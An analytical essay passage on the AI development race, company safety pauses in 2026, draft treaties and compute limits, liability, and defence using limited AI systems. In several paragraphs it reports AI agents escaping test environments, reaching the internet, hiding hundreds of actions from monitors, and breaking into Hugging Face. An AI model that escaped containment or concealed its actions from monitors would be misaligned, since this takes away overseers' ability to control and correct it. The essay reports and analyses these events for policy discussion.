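The percentages follow from made-up inputs, so they should not count as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that a race is dangerous only when one winner takes everything and coming second is worth little. If the second company to build an AI could still make a good profit, a team would gain less by hurrying, which is equivalent to lower enmity. The leading AI companies of 2026 release competing models within weeks of one another and all find customers, which is not much like a race with one prize. Their executives may still believe that the race to superintelligence will have only one winner.

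Another assumption in the model is that precautions always slow a team down. If reliability helps a product succeed, as the commenter in *AI arms race* argued, some precautions raise a team's score, and every team will take those. The race then affects only the precautions that lower a team's score.

The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that the danger is over once that AI succeeds. A careful company might build a safe system first, and a careless one might build a dangerous system a year later. The careful company's win would then protect people only if it could somehow stop the others.

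The model partly fits countries too, though they race for different reasons from companies. Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted a risk of nuclear war to gain an advantage. They think only worldwide coordination can solve this kind of problem. They also hope limited AI would make coordination easier, since a country that could get most of the benefits safely would give up less by agreeing not to build the dangerous kind. This is a good reason to develop limited AI even if it can't win a race by itself.

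### Developers who see no danger

The race model assumes that every team knows how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. A team that thinks disaster is impossible has no reason to slow down, so it takes no precautions. Its rivals may then take fewer precautions so they can keep up.

Bengio and colleagues list several reasons people dismiss the risk. Some think it is small compared with the benefits. Others have money, power or their self-image at stake, and people tend to believe what suits them. A few would welcome more intelligent machines replacing humanity. But a developer could also find LeCun's arguments convincing and reject an oracle in good faith.

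A developer can also estimate the danger correctly and still take too much risk. Suppose a company would earn $20 billion more from the unrestricted version, and a disaster would cost its owners $1 trillion. On those figures alone, it should go ahead if the chance of disaster is less than

$$\frac{20}{1{,}000} = 2\%.$$

If the disaster would also cost everyone else $100 trillion, the limit should be about 0.02 per cent, a hundred times lower. The company has no financial reason to count that larger loss unless somebody makes it pay. Better evidence about the danger would change an honest sceptic's mind, but it would not give the company a financial reason to lower its limit.

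### One developer is enough

If one dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster, the number of developers matters even if each of them is quite careful. Suppose each of $n$ developers has a 5 per cent chance of building the dangerous version. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

The chance that at least one developer would build such a system is about 40 per cent with ten developers and about 64 per cent with twenty. With twenty, somebody would probably build one, even though each developer could truthfully say that it probably never would.

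But developers don't decide independently. They read the same research, hire one another's staff, buy the same chips and react to one another's products. Here is how the answer changes if each of them still has a 5 per cent chance overall:

| How the decisions are connected | At least one of 10 builds it | At least one of 20 builds it |
|---|---|---|
| They all make the same decision | 5% | 5% |
| There is a one in ten chance of a race, in which each has a 50% chance of building it, and nobody builds it otherwise | 10% | 10% |
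| They decide independently | 40% | 64% |
| One developer's decision to build it keeps all the others from doing so | 50% | 100% |

So 40 per cent is roughly right only if the decisions are close to independent. If all developers tend to be careful or careless together, the chance that at least one builds the dangerous version is much lower, though a failure would then usually involve many developers at once. It is also possible that when careful companies hold back, the dangerous version becomes more profitable for the remaining developers, which would raise their chances of building it above 5 per cent.

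Developers also differ in how careful they are. If nine developers each have a 1 per cent chance of building the dangerous version and one has a 41 per cent chance, the average is still 5 per cent. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is about 46 per cent. Persuading the nine careful developers never to build it would only reduce this to 41 per cent. Yet the careful developers are the easiest to persuade and already the most likely to adopt a limited design.

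Building the dangerous version would not necessarily lead to disaster. If one in five such systems caused a disaster, each developer would have a 1 per cent chance of causing one, and the chance of at least one disaster among ten independent developers would be nearly 10 per cent. That is still a very large risk if the disaster is permanent.

### How the companies behaved in 2026

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to pause development if a model's abilities went beyond what its safeguards could handle. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that policy. The company said it faced a "collective action problem". If it paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose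 its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying "highly capable" models in two situations. It originally defined such models as able to fit two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic clearly leads every competitor and can't yet make a strong case that such a model is safe, it will hold the model back, but only for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also hold a model back if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong protections that Anthropic has not matched.

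This closely matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which safety rises and falls with the size of the lead. The policy makes no firm promise for a close race against a careless rival, where the model puts the risk highest. In a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this doesn't oblige it to pause.

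People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that defends the change, points out that the old policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. But it accepts that people could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. On LessWrong, a critic responding to the post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider all such promises worthless. This loss of trust may be the most lasting damage, since companies in a race will hold back only if they can believe one another.

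The pauses later that year are evidence on the other side. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) says the company started its largest planned training run on 28 August. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

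OpenAI paused training again after another agent reached the internet on 20 September. This time it sent teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, and they found several, including a flaw in a widely used data-compression program. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its main safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked this.

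Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The decision came nine months after the company gave up its promise to pause. Amodei announced it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. He had also claimed that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

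In these decisions, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down while their rivals kept going, which counts against the simplest version of the adoption objection, that no company will ever do so. But OpenAI's pauses were short and followed embarrassing failures, and the company then returned to building the same kind of system. A company that pauses general release can also still train a model and use it internally, where many of the year's breaches began. None of these steps replaced a general agent with a limited design, which would mean giving up an advantage for years.

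Amodei hopes for what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence in order to set the example, which encourages others to race as well as to copy its good practices. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. So far, companies seem to copy safety measures that are easy to adopt, and to accept burdensome ones for a few weeks when something has visibly gone wrong.

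### How close the followers are

If a leading company holds back, the delay lasts only until its followers catch up. Some of those followers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the models. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average.

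If that were still the gap, an 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of it, and a year-long pause would leave the careful company well behind. The estimate somewhat supports Anthropic's argument that it can't hold back alone. It also means the number of people able to build a dangerous agent could grow very quickly. Once somebody publishes a capable enough general model, a person with modest skills could remove its safeguards and wrap it in a program that lets it act. The weakest-link calculation would then have to cover thousands of people, many of whom no one could identify.

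The gap may be wider than three months on the long, unfamiliar tasks that matter most. Epoch's estimate comes from test scores, and a model can do well on tests without being as good at those tasks. Followers also learn much from the leaders, by copying their methods and training on their models' answers, so they might slow down if the leaders did. It is hard to say by how much, because the leaders have never stopped for long enough for anyone to find out.

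## What could be done about developers who do not adopt the safer version?

Governments could try to prevent anyone from building unrestricted AI. Careful developers could also use limited systems to defend people against any unrestricted AI that others build anyway.

Prevention would have to be worldwide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

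### What would a ban forbid?

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories want the ban to last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Five Nobel laureates were among the first 50,000 people to sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. The signatories come from across American politics and include Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. But the statement is one sentence long and doesn't define superintelligence or explain who would enforce the ban.

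Scher and colleagues at MIRI try to fill those gaps with a full draft treaty. They define a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the computing power used for training instead. They measure it in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

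| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | The developer hands over its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on the site |
| More than $10^{24}$ | Illegal, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

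By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already over the upper limit, including V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. People could keep using these models, since many are public and nobody can recall them, but could not train them further with more than $10^{23}$ operations.

So the treaty would not require limited designs. A company could keep selling an existing general model as an agent, as long as it didn't train a much better one. Aguirre would stop developers earlier, before they reach human-level general AI, and would restrict the kind of system as well as its size. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that nobody should build a system that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy until its developers can guarantee that it is secure. Until then, developers would have to limit their designs by leaving out at least one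 of the three.

### Counting operations and finding the chips

Any limit on computing power depends on an honest count of the computation used. Suppose a company trains a huge model in secret, has it write a billion pages of answers, and then trains a small model on those pages. If the company reports only the second step, the small model looks harmless. Aguirre's method would count every computation that might have affected the final model, including the work that produced its training data. If another AI wrote the data, the count goes back through that AI's training too, and stops only where a person has significantly changed the material.

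The company would still have to be trusted to tell the truth about what it did. Aguirre therefore wants chips that can produce a cryptographic proof of what code and data went into a model and how much computing it used. The chips could also limit how fast a model runs, which would give its overseers more time to react.

Existing chips can't do this reliably, so Scher and colleagues' plan relies on locating the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The researchers are willing to leave small groups unmonitored because 16 H100s would need around a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and about two years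 to perform $10^{24}$.

Countries would look for hidden chips by examining sales records, electricity use and satellite images. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and the European Union's AI Act already protects people who report breaches of that law. If someone produced credible evidence of a secret site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of being ordered to do so.

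A weakness of the draft treaty is that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Inspections need the agreement of the treaty's executive council, which decides by consensus, and those two countries are its only initial members. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to find out what was there.

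### How a compute limit wears away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. If an ability takes $C_0$ operations today, then after $t$ years it takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}.$$

An ability that needs $10^{26}$ operations now would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^3} \approx 4 \times 10^{24}$$

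in three years. That is still above the treaty's upper limit, but a developer could get under it after about 4.2 years. After about 8.4 years the ability would need only $10^{22}$ operations, and nobody would have to ask permission to build it.

Regulators could lower the limits every year to keep up. But the largest group of chips that people could own without monitoring would then shrink from sixteen to one in about two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

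One proposal is to forbid research that makes training more efficient. Its proponents admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing power alone would only delay a superintelligence. Efficiency also improves unevenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

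Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow many of them. A small group pursuing an unusual idea on ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

Watching researchers also helps less if AI systems do the research. The drafters warned that once existing models could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. Rules written for the AI of 2025 may already be too narrow. On 30 November 2026, a year after the draft came out, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A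 Radical*.

### Making developers pay for harm

Aguirre also proposes legal liability. Anyone who trains or runs a highly capable, general and autonomous system would be strictly liable for the harm it does, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full sum from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

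Weaker systems, and models that used less than a tenth of the computing allowed under his caps, would fall under ordinary law, where the victim usually has to prove fault. This wouldn't force anyone to build a limited system, but it would make one cheaper to own, because a company with a more powerful system would have to pay for every computer its agents broke into, even if nobody proved the company was at fault.

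Liability does much less to prevent a very large disaster. The company described earlier could earn $20 billion more from the unrestricted version, and its owners would lose $1 trillion in a disaster that cost everyone else $100 trillion. If the $1 trillion is all the owners have, a court can't collect any more from them. They would still expect to make more money from the unrestricted version whenever the chance of disaster is below 2 per cent, as they did without the new law. The threat of prison might change an executive's mind where a fine would not, but only if she expects a court to survive the disaster.

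Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized disasters, since an insurer would want to inspect the system before setting a price. But no insurer could cover human extinction, so rules that apply before training matter more than damages paid after a disaster.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

People who build AI have asked for some of these powers. According to the Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to work with other countries on tools that could slow AI development if necessary, but leaves open when to use them.

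Amodei's November proposal goes further because a legal speed limit would also bind his competitors. Phillips reports that, in the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model in research to improve its successors. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under their proposal, developers could pass each level once they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

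These proposals would slow developers down without requiring them to build a different kind of system. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that slowing down would therefore do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is too strong, because a few extra years could be very valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control the systems. But he is right that slowing development would not make them use the time that way.

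The US government has mostly preferred voluntary measures. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord has no legal force but leaves room for later regulation (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). An auditor could approve an unrestricted agent as easily as a limited one.

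Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the U.S. and Chinese governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Despite the name, the talks may concern any kind of AI, because Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence".

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that use AI. The agreement limits AI's autonomy and is the closest the two countries have come to requiring a limited design. But it covers only military uses, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned it. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump also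 said the two countries would adopt some "joint guardrails" and that he was open to reasonable regulation unless it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Some binding rules exist. The United States restricts which AI chips China can buy, and on 16 November it tightened the rules for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Earlier in the year, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that the company then had to disable both. A government can therefore stop a model quickly under existing law. But these controls restrict who may use AI, and leave American companies free to build whatever they like at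 home.

Bills proposed in the United Kingdom and the United States would ban superintelligence. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced the first on 8 September, and it would also commit the government to seeking an international ban, according to Miotti. Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violators could face up to 20 years in prison, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. A company could lose its right to exist, which the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

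The bill quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as any AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Read literally, the definition would forbid a superhuman oracle that takes no actions, perhaps including a fully developed Scientist AI. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far.

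| Measure | Legal force in early December 2026 | Would it require limited designs? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None, it is a request | No |
| Amodei's speed limit | None, it is a proposal | No, only slower development |
| White House accord | None, it is voluntary | No |
| Trump and Xi on military AI | None, it is a spoken understanding | Yes, but only for military decisions |
| US export controls | Binding | No |
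| Sanders and Casar's bill | Not yet law | Partly, since it bans superintelligence and tells a new department to remove risky capabilities |
| Sobel's bill | Not yet law | It bans superintelligence and leaves other AI alone |

The American bill had little chance in 2026, but Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when the Democrats take control of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so even a united party would need at least four Republican votes to pass an AI law. Trump might also veto it. He told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and overriding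 a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

### What would a ban cost?

A ban would delay any benefits that only a superintelligence could bring. Aguirre replies that a very large industry would remain, running smaller models and narrow tools, and that people could lift the limits later if they had strong guarantees of safety. Scher and colleagues want governments to be ready to wait decades, which makes the delay harder to dismiss.

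About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, so that each year of delay costs 30 million lives. Suppose also that building one now has a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and that waiting would remove the danger entirely. On average, waiting then saves

$$0.1 \times 8 \text{ billion} = 800 \text{ million}$$

lives, which is more than the delay costs if the wait is shorter than about 27 years. If waiting only halved the danger, the limit would be about 13 years. Both inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, which would favour a much longer wait. Still, someone who cares mainly about people alive today can reasonably oppose a very long ban without thinking the danger is small.

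Critics also worry about who would hold power under a ban. The draft treaty would give two governments a veto over its main decisions, a list of where most of the world's AI chips are, and the ability to track researchers from job to job. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but they expect worse without a treaty, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This comparison is fair if somebody can build an obedient superintelligence soon. If nobody can, as Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere in their paper, they need to defend the surveillance as a burden worth accepting to prevent extinction.

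Enforcement could be dangerous too. Under the draft treaty, countries would start with diplomacy and sanctions against violators, but could use other means to disrupt a project that continued. One reason for gathering chips in known places is to make them easier to disable. If the violator has nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The attackers might also be wrong about what the data centre was doing.

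But a race without a treaty carries a similar risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argues that a country openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage by its rivals, including attacks on data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). With a treaty, the rivals could at least turn to inspectors and an agreed procedure first.

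The treaty also has to work better than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, from which Scher and colleagues borrow much of it. Most countries joined that treaty, and it probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea left. The world has lived with those exceptions so far, but with superintelligence even one might be too many. The researchers don't claim that their treaty would last forever, and they admit that governments may one day have to choose between tolerating a secret project and racing against it.

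### Could limited systems defend everyone else?

Some defence will be necessary even if governments agree on a ban, because they could not recall every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. On 1 December, the day after Amodei and Altman asked for limits, Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download and modify.

Bengio's case for defence begins with the guardrail, which only has to judge actions that other systems propose. Developers would normally attach guardrails to their own agents. If a developer refuses to limit its AI, the people that AI would have to deal with could still install guardrails of their own. A bank could check each transfer, and a company that makes DNA could check each order. Limited systems could also find software flaws before attackers do, or help design vaccines.

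Defenders should have more computing power as well. Suppose careful companies and governments have a hundred times as much as the largest reckless group. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the group will be able to train a system with that ability about 4.2 years after the defenders could. The defenders could use that time to find out what such a system can do and fix the weaknesses it would exploit.

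In practice the head start may be much shorter, because it depends on the reckless group training its own model from scratch. The group could instead steal a model or start from a published one. Epoch AI estimated that published models lagged the best models by about three months. Defenders would also have to use much of their computing power for defence while still serving customers.

Attackers have another advantage, because they can keep trying. If a guardrail stops 99 per cent of attacks and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is

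$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

Successful attacks might be tolerable if each one means a stolen password, but disastrous if each one means a new biological virus. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to be too dangerous and too difficult to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even if defenders would eventually win, attackers may have AI systems that can break into most software before defenders have finished repairing it.

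Yudkowsky objects to relying on limited systems at all. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A system that repairs software or designs vaccines doesn't stop a laboratory in another country. He uses destroying the world's AI chips as an example of the scale of action he thinks is necessary. A system that could do that would have to plan and act far better than people can, so it would itself be the kind of dangerous AI its makers were trying to prevent.

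It is hard to see how a limited AI could stop these developers alone, but governments can stop a laboratory with police, inspectors and sanctions. They often lack information, which fairly weak AI systems could supply. One system could compare electricity records with satellite pictures to find hidden data centres, and another could check proofs, generated by the chips, of what they had been used to train. Neither would need to be an agent, and neither would be much use for taking over the world. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that governments haven't agreed to stop anyone, and that better information does not by itself change what they want.

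Limited systems are a more promising defence against the kind of AI that caused trouble in 2026 than against a superintelligence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got in through flaws that better software could have closed, and a guardrail doesn't need to be very intelligent to detect an agent attacking a stranger's computer. A superintelligence would be much harder to stop because it could look for attacks that the guardrail would miss. Defenders would have the best chance if they started work before such a system existed, so they would still depend on bans and limits to give them time.
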